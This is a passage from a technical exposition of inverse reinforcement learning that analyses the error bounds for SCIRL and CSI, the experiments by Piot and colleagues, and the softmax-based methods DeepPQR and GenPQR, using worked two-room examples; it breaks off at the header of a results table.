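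Users without a simulator need recordings of varied actions anyway, to train an agent on the learned reward. Klein's mountain-car experiment used random trajectories for this step. CSI could have used them for its regression too, and then it would not have needed invented targets for the states and actions they covered.

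## What the error bounds guarantee

Klein and colleagues proved an error bound for SCIRL, and Klein's thesis contains another for CSI. Neither bound covers invented values for actions the expert never took, so both apply only when the user estimates the missing values from data.

Both bounds limit the expert's loss under the recovered reward. This loss is the gap in value between the optimal policy and the expert's policy, averaged over the expert's stationary distribution $\rho_E$. If the loss is zero, the expert is optimal from every state it visits in the long run.

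### The SCIRL theorem

Let $R$ be the reward that SCIRL returns, $V^*$ the value of the best policy for it and $V^{\pi_E}$ the value of the expert's policy. The theorem is

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi_E}(s)\big] \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar\epsilon_Q + \epsilon_C\,\frac{2\gamma\lVert R\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the classification error and $\lVert R\rVert_\infty$ is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative.

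The term $\bar\epsilon_Q$ comes from errors in the feature expectations. If the estimate $\hat\mu^E(s,a)$ is off, the score of action $a$ is off by $\epsilon_Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot(\hat\mu^E(s,a)-\mu^E(s,a))$. $\bar\epsilon_Q$ is the largest of these errors in each state minus the smallest, averaged over $\rho_E$, so an error that raises all the scores in a state equally adds nothing to it. SCIRL's substitute for missing actions creates errors that differ between actions, and in the two-room example where it led to a constant reward, $\bar\epsilon_Q$ was 1.

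$C$ is the concentration coefficient, which Klein took from a 2007 paper by Rémi Munos:

$$C = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(t), \qquad c(t) = \max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t,\,s}\frac{(\rho_E^\top P_{\pi_1}\cdots P_{\pi_t})(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

Suppose an agent starts in a state drawn from $\rho_E$ and follows any sequence of policies for $t$ steps, possibly a different one at each step. Then $c(t)$ is the largest factor by which the agent's probability of being in some state can exceed the expert's. $C$ is the discounted average of these factors. It is at least 1, and it is large if other policies can easily reach states that the expert rarely visits.

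### The proof in three steps

The proof first reduces the loss over an endless future to a loss at a single step. Let

$$B(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) - V^{\pi_E}(s)$$

be the most that the expert could gain in state $s$ by choosing one action freely and then returning to the usual policy. This is the Bellman residual. The expert's total loss in $s$ is at most $B(s)$ plus the discounted loss that remains in the next state, if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ chooses the action. Applying the same inequality to the next state, and the one after, gives

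$$V^* - V^{\pi_E} \le \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t P_{\pi^*}^t B.$$

The sum is taken along the optimal policy's path, but the classification error covers only the expert's states. The coefficient relates the two by limiting how much more often the optimal policy can visit a state. At step $t$, the optimal policy is in any given state at most $c(t)$ times as often as the expert, so the average loss is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $B$ over $\rho_E$.

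The next step compares the best action with the classifier's choice $\pi_C(s)$. If the scores were exact, the classifier would choose the action with the highest $Q^{\pi_E}$, and there would be no loss. With inexact scores, it can choose a worse action only if the two actions' errors differ by at least the gap in their $Q^{\pi_E}$ values. The loss is therefore at most the spread of errors in that state, which averages $\bar\epsilon_Q$.

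The last step compares the classifier's choice with the expert's. The difference is zero in states where they agree. If they disagree, the immediate reward is the same because it depends only on the state, but the next state may differ. All of the expert's values lie between $-\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ and $\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference, discounted by one step, is at most $2\gamma\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. A disagreement occurs with probability $\epsilon_C$.

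If the reward also depends on the action, the immediate rewards can differ too, and the factor $\gamma$ disappears from the last term. Piot and colleagues give the bound in this form. They also compute the coefficient from the path of the optimal policy alone, which is all the first step of the proof requires. This makes the coefficient smaller, but computing it requires first finding the optimal policy for the recovered reward.

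### The CSI theorem

CSI computes its reward from the classifier's scores $q$ by the inverse Bellman equation. The exact result is $R_C$, and the regression returns an approximation $\hat R_C$. Klein's theorem, with a proof he credits to Bilal Piot, limits the expert's loss under $\hat R_C$:

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*(s)-V^{\pi_E}(s)\big] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\epsilon_C\,\Delta q + \epsilon_R\,(1+C_{\pi^*})\Big).$$

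$\Delta q$ is the largest gap between the best and worst scores in any state. The regression error $\epsilon_R$ is the largest distance between $\hat R_C$ and $R_C$ over the actions in each state, averaged over $\rho_E$. $C_{\pi^*}$ has the same form as $C$ but involves only the policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for $\hat R_C$.

The term with $\epsilon_R$ accounts for replacing $\hat R_C$ with $R_C$. The replacement changes the expert's value by at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, because an agent that starts from the state distribution $\rho_E$ and follows the expert keeps that distribution. It changes the value of $\pi^*$ by at most $C_{\pi^*}$ times that bound, because $\pi^*$ may lead to a different distribution.

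The remaining term is the expert's loss under $R_C$ itself. Because the scores are the optimal action-values for $R_C$, the expert loses at most $\Delta q$ at each step where it disagrees with the classifier. Such steps have probability $\epsilon_C$, so the average loss per step is at most $\epsilon_C \Delta q$. Summing over the discounted future gives a bound of $\epsilon_C \Delta q/(1-\gamma)$.

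The concentration coefficient therefore multiplies only the regression error in CSI, whereas in SCIRL it multiplies every error term. This is because SCIRL's scores are calculated as if the expert chose every action after the first, so they can fail to reflect a better path that departs from the expert's for several steps. CSI's scores are optimal values for $R_C$ and already account for such paths.

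Klein also points out that SCIRL's classifier uses features that contain the dynamics, while CSI's does not. The same $\epsilon_C$ in both formulas may therefore describe an easy task for one classifier and a hard one for the other. SCIRL's error also depends on the estimated feature expectations, because they determine which decision rules the classifier can represent.

Klein considered $\epsilon_R$ easier to control than $\bar\epsilon_Q$, because regression is a standard problem with many good methods. This seems right, but regression error is ordinarily reported as an average over the data, while the theorem uses the error for the worst action in each state. If all actions are equally common in the data, the worst-action error can be as large as the average error multiplied by the number of actions. On the highway, with five actions, an average absolute error of 0.01 could mean an $\epsilon_R$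 of 0.05. The states in the regression data would also have to be distributed like the expert's, which random exploration does not guarantee.

### The coefficient in the two rooms

In the two-room example, the expert ends up in room 2 and stays there, so $\rho_E$ assigns no probability to room 1. Another policy can reach room 1 in one step, so the ratio in $c(1)$ has a zero in the denominator and $C$ is infinite.

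SCIRL's answer of (−1, 1) is still right, and it stays the same even if the classifier receives only the example from room 2. The expert's loss under that reward is zero, but the theorem gives no finite bound on that loss.

The infinite coefficient does point to a real danger when the reward can depend on actions. Consider a reward of 10 for staying in room 1, 1 for staying in room 2 and 0 for switching. The expert's action in room 2 has a value of 2. Switching to room 1 has a value of 0.5 in SCIRL's calculation, because the expert would switch straight back. With exact feature expectations, the classifier is therefore right in room 2, and $\epsilon_C$ and $\bar\epsilon_Q$ are both zero. But an agent that switches to room 1 and stays there collects a discounted reward of 10, so the expert's loss is 8. With a penalty on the weights, SCIRL would not choose this reward, because staying in room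 1 never appears in the feature expectations for room 2 and would get a weight of zero. However, the theorem does not assume such a penalty.

Adding some noise makes the coefficient finite. Suppose every move ends in the wrong room with probability 0.1. The expert is then in room 1 for 10 per cent of the time and in room 2 for 90 per cent. Another policy can raise the probability of room 1 to 90 per cent, nine times the expert's share, at any step after the start. With a discount factor of 0.5,

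$$C = 0.5\,\big(1 + 9\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots)\big) = 5.$$

Now take a larger problem with this coefficient and discount factor, a classification error of 1 per cent, exact feature expectations and a largest reward of 1. (In the two rooms themselves, no deterministic classifier can have an error of 1 per cent, because its smallest possible error above zero is 10 per cent.) The bound is

$$\frac{5}{0.5}\times 0.01\times\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5} = 0.2.$$

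Values in such a problem lie between −2 and 2, so no loss can exceed 4, and a limit of 0.2 is informative.

The bound deteriorates quickly as these conditions change. If a move goes wrong with probability $p$ no greater than one half, the coefficient in the two rooms is $1/(2p)$. More reliable moves make the expert's preference easier to infer, but at $p=0.01$ the coefficient is 50 and the bound rises to 2. A longer horizon has an even stronger effect:

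| Discount factor | $C$ with $p=0.1$ | SCIRL bound at 1% error | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 8.92 | 1,766 | 200 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is almost nine times the largest possible loss. The classifier would have to make fewer than about 12 mistakes per million decisions for the bound to fall to 1 per cent of that loss.

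Klein's mountain car experiments fall outside the bound's useful range for another reason. The demonstrations omitted a region that other policies can enter, so a coefficient based on the demonstrated states is infinite. SCIRL still drove the car well, but the bound does not explain this success.

For CSI, the outcome depends more on the regression. Table A, which holds the margin classifier's scores for the two rooms, has a $\Delta q$ of 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, a 1 per cent classification error and an exact regression, the bound is 0.02, or 0.027 after scaling the scores so that the largest reward is 1. Other scores can have a larger $\Delta q$. Klein warns that $\Delta q$ may hide another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a largest reward of 1, $\Delta q$ can reach 4 here, which gives a bound of 0.08.

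If the learned reward makes the expert's policy optimal, $C_{\pi^*}$ is 1 and a regression error of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the bound. In the noisy rooms, the same error can add up to 0.12. Klein notes that computing $C_{\pi^*}$ requires knowing the learned reward, and suggests using the maximum over all policies as an upper limit that is available beforehand. He describes this maximum as smaller than SCIRL's coefficient, since it does not allow a change of policy at every step. In the noisy rooms, however, both are 5, because an agent that always heads for room 1 gains nothing by changing policy.

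### The zero reward and the claim of uniqueness

The zero reward satisfies the SCIRL theorem trivially, so in that case the user learns nothing about the expert from the bound. With zero weights, $\bar\epsilon_Q$ and $\lVert R\rVert_\infty$ are also zero, so both sides of the inequality are zero whenever $C$ is finite.

Klein and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that the weights come from a classifier, and that a classifier with zero weights has to choose at random. Its error is then $(|A|-1)/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, which gives ½ in the two rooms and 0.8 on the highway. They called this the worst possible error, but a classifier that always chose a wrong action would have an error of 1. Still, a training algorithm that can do better than guessing will normally do so.

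This reply depends on the training rather than the theorem. It works if some weights predict the expert's actions better than chance. It fails for the expert who always switches rooms, for whom SCIRL returned the zero reward. It also requires reasonably accurate feature expectations, because SCIRL's substitute for missing actions let a constant reward classify both rooms perfectly.

Rewards that are almost trivial present a subtler problem. Klein and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a constant multiplies both sides of the bound, so one can fix the largest reward at 1. This rescaling turns (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1) but leaves (0.999, 1) unchanged. Under the reward (0.999, 1), the expert's policy is the only optimal one in the two rooms and a classifier with exact feature expectations makes no mistakes, but even the worst policy loses only 0.001. That difference might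 be too small to affect an agent trained by an approximate algorithm. SCIRL's large-margin loss discourages such rewards by requiring a difference of 2 between the rooms. The theorem measures a classifier only by its mistakes, so it applies equally to classifiers with and without a margin.

Klein and colleagues also derive a stronger result: with exact feature expectations and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is the only optimal one for the recovered reward. This requires the classifier to score the expert's action strictly above all others. Suppose an expert always takes action 1 and the classifier breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list. With zero weights, the classifier would copy this expert without error, but every policy would be optimal for the recovered reward. The proof in Klein's thesis assumes that the highest-scoring action is unique, which rules out ties.

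The expert also has to visit every state. Klein includes this condition in the corresponding result for CSI but omits it for SCIRL. SCIRL needs it too. In the example with a reward of 10 for staying in room 1, all the classifier's decisions in the visited room were correct, but the expert was far from optimal for that reward. Without the condition, CSI can also fail, though less badly. A score table that prefers "stay" in both rooms has zero classification error under $\rho_E$, but its exact reward makes the expert optimal only from room 2.

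### A bound for the classifier alone

If the aim is only to imitate the expert, the user could stop after training a classifier. In 2013, Piot and colleagues asked whether estimating a reward was worth the trouble, and proved a bound for the plain classifier to compare with SCIRL's. For every reward $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^{\pi_E}_R(s) - V^{\pi_C}_R(s)\big] \le \frac{2\lVert R\rVert_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C .$$

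The proof bounds how much the classifier's policy would gain, at each step along the expert's path, from taking the expert's action once. The gain is zero where both choose the same action and at most $2\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ elsewhere. Summing over the discounted future gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. All states on the path come from the expert's distribution, so the concentration coefficient is 1. The expert doesn't have to be optimal and may even choose actions at random.

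With a discount factor of 0.5, a largest reward of 1 and a 1 per cent classification error, the bound is 0.08. Piot and colleagues compared this bound with an earlier one for tasks of a fixed length, informally treating $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the length. For an optimal expert and the same values, the earlier bound is 0.32.

In the noisy two-room example, the bound is larger than the actual loss. A classifier that always stays is wrong only in room 1, so its error is 10 per cent and the bound is 0.8. Under the reward (−1, 1), the expert's average value is 1.6 and the classifier's is about 1.33, so the actual loss is about 0.27.

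Without noise, the same classifier's error and the bound are both zero, because $\rho_E$ gives no weight to room 1, where an agent that starts there would stay. Piot and colleagues also give a bound for demonstrations drawn from another distribution of states, with a coefficient that compares the expert's later visits with that distribution. If the demonstrations are spread evenly over the two rooms, the coefficient is 1.5, the error of always staying is ½, and the bound is 6. The largest possible loss is 4, and the average loss under (−1, 1) is 1.

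From the comparison with SCIRL, Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds error. SCIRL's bound includes an extra term for the feature expectations and a coefficient that can be much larger than 1. But the two theorems limit different losses:

| Method | Whose loss, and under which reward | Bound on the numbers above |
|---|---|---|
| SCIRL, exact feature expectations | The expert's, under the recovered reward | 0.2 |
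| CSI, exact regression | The expert's, under the recovered reward | at most 0.08 |
| Plain classifier | The classifier's, under any reward up to size 1 | 0.08 |

The SCIRL and CSI theorems do not limit how much worse than the expert an agent trained on the recovered reward can do under the expert's true reward, which matters to anyone who wants a good imitation. Suppose the recovered reward in the deterministic rooms were (1, 0.99). An expert who stays in room 2 would collect 1.98, only 0.01 less than the optimum, but an agent trained on this reward would go to room 1 and stay there. If the true reward is (−1, 1), that agent loses 2 compared with the expert. SCIRL would not return this reward, because it makes the classifier wrong in both rooms, but the expert's small loss alone does not exclude it.

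The figures of 0.2 and 0.08 therefore do not show that a classifier imitates better than an agent trained on SCIRL's reward. Piot and colleagues have a stronger case about CSI, because optimizing its exact reward reproduces the classifier's own decisions as long as the environment stays the same.

The plain bound also becomes uninformative for long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent error, it is 200, the largest possible loss. The bound has to hold for every reward, including the one for which the mistakes cause the greatest loss. The loss from a typical mistake depends on the true reward, and Piot and colleagues investigated this experimentally.

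### One hundred random decision problems

They used 100 Garnet problems, which lacked the grid structure of their later RCAL tests. Each had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Every action in every state could lead to between 2 and 5 next states, with the states and their probabilities chosen at random. The discount factor was 0.99.

For each problem, the experimenters computed an optimal expert and recorded single trajectories of 50 to 500 steps. They repeated this 100 times per problem, so each average covers 10,000 runs. They compared a margin classifier, SCIRL in its original form, and the relative-entropy method of Boularias, Kober and Peters, which also received 50 random trajectories of ten steps. They measured the share of the expert's value that the learned policy lost under the true reward, averaged equally over all states.

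They varied only the type of true reward:

| True reward | Construction | Result with the original dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | An independent normal number for each state-action pair | Classifier better as demonstrations grew longer |
| Sparse | Between 0 and 1 on at most 2% of the pairs, 0 on the rest | Reward methods improved and the classifier got slightly worse |
| State-only | An independent normal number for each state | Reward methods clearly better than the classifier |

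The normally distributed numbers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward methods did best when the true reward depended on the state alone.

Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead the expert must look. With a dense reward, the immediate reward often determines which action is best, and mistakes are easy to recover from because the next state also offers good rewards. The largest of 5 to 10 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.2 to 1.5, so nearly every state has an action with a high reward. A reward method must also estimate between 250 and 1,000 separate rewards from at most 500 expert steps.

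With a state-only reward, all actions in a state give the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead, so one mistake can put the agent on a poor path. This reward is simpler to learn because it has one value per state, or 50 to 100 numbers in total. The path also matters when the reward is sparse, because the agent has to find the few state-action pairs with a nonzero reward.

As in Klein's highway tests, the reward methods had an advantage over the classifier, because the experimenters turned the rewards into policies by exact planning with the true transition probabilities. They did this to keep the errors of approximate planning out of the comparison. The type of reward must also matter, because the same planning was available with dense rewards and the classifier still won there.

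These tests also fall outside the SCIRL theorem, because SCIRL had only the expert's transitions and used its substitute for the other actions, and because the measure weighted all states equally instead of by $\rho_E$. Piot and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theoretical explanation for why the reward methods did better with some types of reward.

### The same problems with altered dynamics

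A policy is fixed once learned, but an agent can plan again with the same reward if the environment changes. To test whether this helps, the experimenters created 50 versions of each problem in which every action could lead to the same next states, but with new probabilities. With 100 problems and 100 demonstrations for each, every average covered 500,000 results.

The experiment included an agent that copied the original expert perfectly and kept the same policy in the altered problem. No method that imitates only the expert's decisions can be expected to do better than this agent. Losses were measured relative to a new expert, who was optimal for the altered dynamics and the same true reward.

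With dense rewards, the best action mostly depended on the immediate payoff, which had not changed, so the perfect copy lost little and the classifier remained the better choice. With sparse rewards, the perfect copy lost much more, and SCIRL and the relative-entropy method both outperformed it when the demonstrations were long enough. With state-only rewards, they outperformed it with shorter demonstrations.

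The tests with changed dynamics are stronger evidence for estimating a reward than the tests with unchanged dynamics. A better classifier could in principle have closed the gap when the dynamics stayed the same, but even a perfect one would have done worse once they changed. The comparison assumes that somebody knows the new transition probabilities or can learn them, and that planning with them is feasible. The changes were also limited, since they never opened a new path or made an old one impossible.

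Piot and colleagues suggested combining demonstrations from several altered versions of a problem to learn a reward that is less sensitive to such changes. They were thinking of applications involving people, where each person could be treated as a slightly different version of the same decision process.

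## Probabilistic classification followed by Bellman regressions

SCIRL and CSI assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so the user must supply the margin and the data on other actions. An expert who sometimes takes a worse action provides both, but converting the frequencies of those actions into action-values requires an assumption about how the expert makes mistakes.

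### The softmax expert

The usual assumption is that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its action-value:

$$\pi_E(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp Q(s,b)} .$$

The action-values satisfy a modified Bellman equation, known as the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b \exp Q(s,b).$$

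The soft value $V(s)$ replaces the highest action-value. For example, if two actions have values of 2 and 0, the soft value is about 2.13.

Economists and computer scientists developed this model separately. In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, the expert receives a random bonus for each action before every decision and takes the action with the highest total. The choices look partly random to an observer who can't see the bonuses. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. In the computer scientists' maximum-entropy version, the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, which leads to the same formula.

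Another parameter, the temperature, sets how random the expert's behaviour is. Doubling both the temperature and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so researchers usually set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in units of the expert's noise. The observer must also assume a discount factor.

Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The soft value is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

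$$\log \pi_E(a|s) - \log \pi_E(b|s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

If a driver brakes nine times out of ten in some situation and otherwise keeps going, the action-value of braking is higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.20. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method is based on this inversion from choice probabilities to differences in action-value. It avoids re-solving the decision problem for every candidate set of reward parameters, which John Rust's 1987 study of bus engine replacement had to do.

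A probabilistic classifier, which returns a probability for each action instead of a single decision, can estimate these differences. A common way to train one is to maximize the average log-probability it assigns to the expert's choices. In the two-room example, the user chose the margin classifier's gap of 1, but here the gap comes from counting how often the expert takes each action.

### The log-probability as a reward

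CSI would now apply the inverse Bellman equation to the classifier's scores. With log-probabilities as scores and the soft value in place of the maximum, there is nothing to subtract. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the soft value of every state is $\log 1 = 0$, and the equation returns

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s).$$

The expert's log-probabilities are therefore a reward for which a softmax expert would behave exactly as observed. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, call this the trivial solution. It doesn't require knowing where actions lead, and it rewards the agent for doing what the expert usually does. It is still useful for comparing policies, because it gives the correct difference in value between any two as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same.

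All other rewards that explain the behaviour differ from this one by potential-based shaping:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s) + c(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, c(s').$$

The function $c(s)$ is the per-state offset that no classifier can determine, and it equals the soft value of the state under the reward $r$. To choose among these rewards, the user states a normalization:

$$\sum_a \mu(a|s)\, r(s,a) = g(s) \quad \text{in every state.}$$

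Here $\mu$ is a reference policy and $g$ a known function. If $g$ is zero and $\mu$ always takes one particular action, the condition sets that action's reward to zero. If $\mu$ instead gives all actions equal weight, the rewards in each state sum to zero. Each state has one condition and one unknown offset, and van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one reward satisfies them all.

CSI's offsets came from the classifier's penalty on large weights, which is unrelated to the expert. A normalization can also be wrong, but it is an explicit assumption about the reward that people can dispute.

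### DeepPQR and the anchor action

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward, in the order of the letters in its name. The method relies on an anchor action, whose reward the user knows in every state. The usual example is doing nothing, for a reward of zero, as when a company stays out of a market and makes no profit there.

Geng and colleagues estimated the expert's policy with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which fits a policy alongside a second network trained to distinguish the policy's choices from the expert's. Any other estimator of the expert's probabilities would also work.

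The Q-function takes two steps. Let $a_0$ be the anchor action and $F(s) = Q(s,a_0)$ its action-value. The softmax formula gives the soft value of any state as $F(s) - \log \pi_E(a_0|s)$. Inserting this into the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action leaves $F$ as the only unknown:

$$F(s) = g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(s') - \log \pi_E(a_0|s') \,\big|\, s, a_0\big].$$

This amounts to a decision problem in which the anchor is the only action available, so there is nothing to optimize. The algorithm starts with a guess for $F$, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition under the anchor action, fits a new $F$ to the results by regression, and repeats. The log-probabilities then give the other action-values:

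$$Q(s,a) = F(s) + \log \pi_E(a|s) - \log \pi_E(a_0|s).$$

The last step subtracts the discounted soft value of the next state from $Q(s,a)$. A regression on all transitions estimates that value, much as CSI's regression averages over the possible next states.

With exact probabilities and known transitions, this procedure recovers the true reward. When it learns both from data, Geng and colleagues show that, at a temperature of 1, the policy step contributes at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in any log-probability to the error. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, this multiplier is 20.

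On synthetic data, DeepPQR recovered the reward more accurately than three alternatives. One treated action-values as rewards, another assumed the reward depends only on the state, and the third assumed a linear reward. The experimenters shifted every method's estimates so that the anchor action had zero reward, since only DeepPQR had been given this information. They also warned that DeepPQR may not perform well if the anchor assumption is false.

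They then applied it to 11 airlines' decisions about whether to enter 1,770 markets between pairs of American cities, with staying out as the anchor. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. This is plausible, but it is a weak test because nobody knows the true rewards. The estimated reward also predicted entry decisions better than the linear method did. When the experimenters raised the number of competitors in each market from 5 to 9, the predicted chance of entry fell for most airlines but rose for American. They attributed the exception to influences missing from the data.

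### GenPQR

DeepPQR's central regression can use only the transitions in which the expert took the anchor action, so it has little data when the expert rarely takes that action. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut first posted a method without this restriction in September 2025 and later revised it under the name GenPQR. It also works with any reference policy, so the user doesn't need an anchor action.

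The method solves for the offsets directly. Inserting the shaped form of the reward into the normalization gives

$$c(s) = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\Big[g(s) - \log \pi_E(a|s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,c(s')\Big].$$

This is an ordinary Bellman equation. The offset $c(s)$ is the value of following the reference policy $\mu$ for a reward of $g(s) - \log \pi_E(a|s)$. Finding the offsets therefore only requires evaluating a known policy. GenPQR works with the corresponding action-values, with the sign reversed:

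$$Q_\mu(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \mu(a'|s')\, Q_\mu(s',a').$$

The normalized reward is then

$$r(s,a) = g(s) + Q_\mu(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b|s)\, Q_\mu(s,b).$$

The equation for $Q_\mu$ is linear, because it contains an average over the next actions instead of a maximum or a logarithm of exponentials. The algorithm solves it from recorded transitions $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$:

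1. Train a probabilistic classifier on the pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ to obtain estimated probabilities $\hat\pi$.
2. Set $\hat Q$ to zero.
3. For every transition, compute the target $y_i = \log \hat\pi(a_i|s_i) - g(s_i) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \mu(a'|s'_i)\, \hat Q(s'_i,a')$.
4. Fit a new $\hat Q$ by regressing the targets on the pairs $(s_i,a_i)$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of $K$ rounds.
6. Insert $\hat Q$ into the formula for the normalized reward.

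Unlike CSI, GenPQR has to repeat the regression, because each state's offset depends on the offsets of the next states. The error from the starting guess shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, so the number of rounds only needs to grow logarithmically with the sample size.

When the reference is an anchor action, GenPQR and DeepPQR are designed to estimate the same reward. However, GenPQR uses every transition in each round, so a regressor that shares information between actions can learn about the anchor action from the others. GenPQR also does not need DeepPQR's final regression.

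### Normalized rewards for the two rooms

Suppose the two-room expert now takes its usual action (switching in room 1, staying in room 2) 90 per cent of the time and the other action 10 per cent of the time. The discount factor is still 0.5. The log-probabilities are −0.11 for the usual action and −2.30 for the other.

Let "stay" be the anchor, with a reward of 0. Staying in room 1 leads back to room 1, so its $Q_\mu$ satisfies $Q_\mu = -2.30 + 0.5\,Q_\mu$, which gives −4.61. The same calculation gives −0.21 for staying in room 2. Switching out of room 1 has a log-probability of −0.11 and leads to room 2, so its $Q_\mu$ is $-0.11 + 0.5 \times (-0.21)$, or about −0.21. The reward for switching in room 1 is this value minus the value of staying there, which is 4.39. In room 2, the reward for switching is −4.39.

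| Room and action | Frequency | Log-probability | Reward if "stay" earns 0 | Reward if each room sums to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, switch | 90% | −0.11 | 4.39 | 1.10 |
| 1, stay | 10% | −2.30 | 0 | −1.10 |
| 2, stay | 90% | −0.11 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2, switch | 10% | −2.30 | −4.39 | −1.10 |

All three rewards lead a softmax expert to make the same choices. Under the anchored reward, the soft value is 4.61 in room 1 and 0.21 in room 2, since only an agent in room 1 can collect the reward for leaving. Switching therefore gives up 2.20 of discounted future value. Switching must still be better than staying by $\log 9$, or about 2.20, so its reward has to be twice $\log 9$, or 4.39. Room 1 is thus the more valuable room under this normalization, even though the expert usually leaves it.

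The reward that sums to zero depends only on whether the agent does what the expert usually does, as does the reward that CSI derived from table A. If we swap the effects of the two actions but keep the expert's frequencies, this reward stays the same, while the anchored reward for switching shrinks to 1.46 in room 1 and −1.46 in room 2. Stating a normalization therefore does not guarantee that the reward reflects where the actions lead. We also cannot tell from the behaviour which normalization is right, because if $g$ is −2.20 in room 1 and 2.20 in room 2, the same data yield a reward that depends only on the room.

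In the example, with exact regressions and "stay" as the anchor, the estimated reward for switching out of room 1 is 2.20 after one round, 3.30 after two and 3.85 after three, with the remaining error halving each round.

### The error bound and the nearly deterministic expert

Where the theorems for SCIRL and CSI limit the expert's loss, van der Laan and colleagues bound the distance between the estimated reward and the true normalized one. If we merge their coverage constants into a single $C$, the bound on the root-mean-square error over the demonstrated state-action pairs is

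$$\lVert \hat r - r \rVert \le \sqrt{M}\,\Big[\sqrt{C}\,\gamma^K D + \kappa\,(\epsilon_F + \rho_Q) + 2\kappa\sqrt{2/p}\;\rho_\pi\Big], \qquad \kappa = 1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}.$$

It holds with a probability that the user chooses in advance. Inside the brackets are three sources of error:

- $\gamma^K D$ is what remains of the initial error $D$ after $K$ rounds.
- $\epsilon_F$ measures how badly the chosen type of regressor can represent the targets, and $\rho_Q$ is the regression's statistical error.
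- $\rho_\pi$ is the classifier's error, measured by how far its probabilities are from the expert's.

More data reduces $\rho_Q$ and $\rho_\pi$ but not $\epsilon_F$. The other constants describe how well the demonstrations cover the reference policy. $M$ is the largest ratio between the reference policy's probability for an action and the expert's. $C$ limits how much more often a state-action pair can occur under the reference policy than in the demonstrations, a role similar to that of the concentration coefficient. $p$ is the smallest probability of any action in any state.

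An expert who almost never errs makes all three constants worse. In the two-room example, with "stay" as the anchor and data from the expert's long-run behaviour, $M$ and $C$ are both 10 and $p$ is 0.1. The bound then multiplies the classifier's error by about 118. If the expert takes the usual action 99.9 per cent of the time, the multiplier rises to about 92,000.

These are worst-case figures, but the difficulty also arises in ordinary samples. In 1,000 visits to a room, an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 occurs once on average, and in more than a third of such samples it never occurs. The observed frequency is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. In the softmax model, no finite reward produces a fully deterministic expert, the kind SCIRL and CSI were designed for.

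In practice, users keep the estimated probabilities away from zero. In their simulations, van der Laan and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, then rescaled them to sum to 1. The limits prevent extreme values but bias the result. For the 99.9 per cent expert, the anchored reward for leaving room 1 should be 13.8, but the limits lower it to 9.2.

If the reference policy is the expert's own, $M$ and $C$ are both 1 in the two rooms, and the multiplier falls from 118 to 18 for the 90 per cent expert and from 92,000 to 179 for the 99.9 per cent expert. But the user must then know the average reward that the expert earns in each state, which usually requires another source of data.

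### Simulations with 100 random seeds

Van der Laan and colleagues compared GenPQR with DeepPQR in a version of Geng and colleagues' synthetic environment. States have five continuous dimensions, the discount factor is 0.9, and each trajectory has ten steps. The simulated expert follows the softmax model exactly, and the anchor action's true reward is zero. The researchers repeated each test with 100 random seeds and measured the mean squared error of the estimated reward.

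In the first test, GenPQR and DeepPQR received the same policy estimate from AIRL, so any difference between them had to come from the later steps. With 200 trajectories and a rarely chosen anchor, GenPQR's error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60.

A test with 1,000 trajectories and a more common anchor varied the components:

| Method | Policy estimate | Regression | Reward error | Correlation with true reward |
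|---|---|---|---|---|
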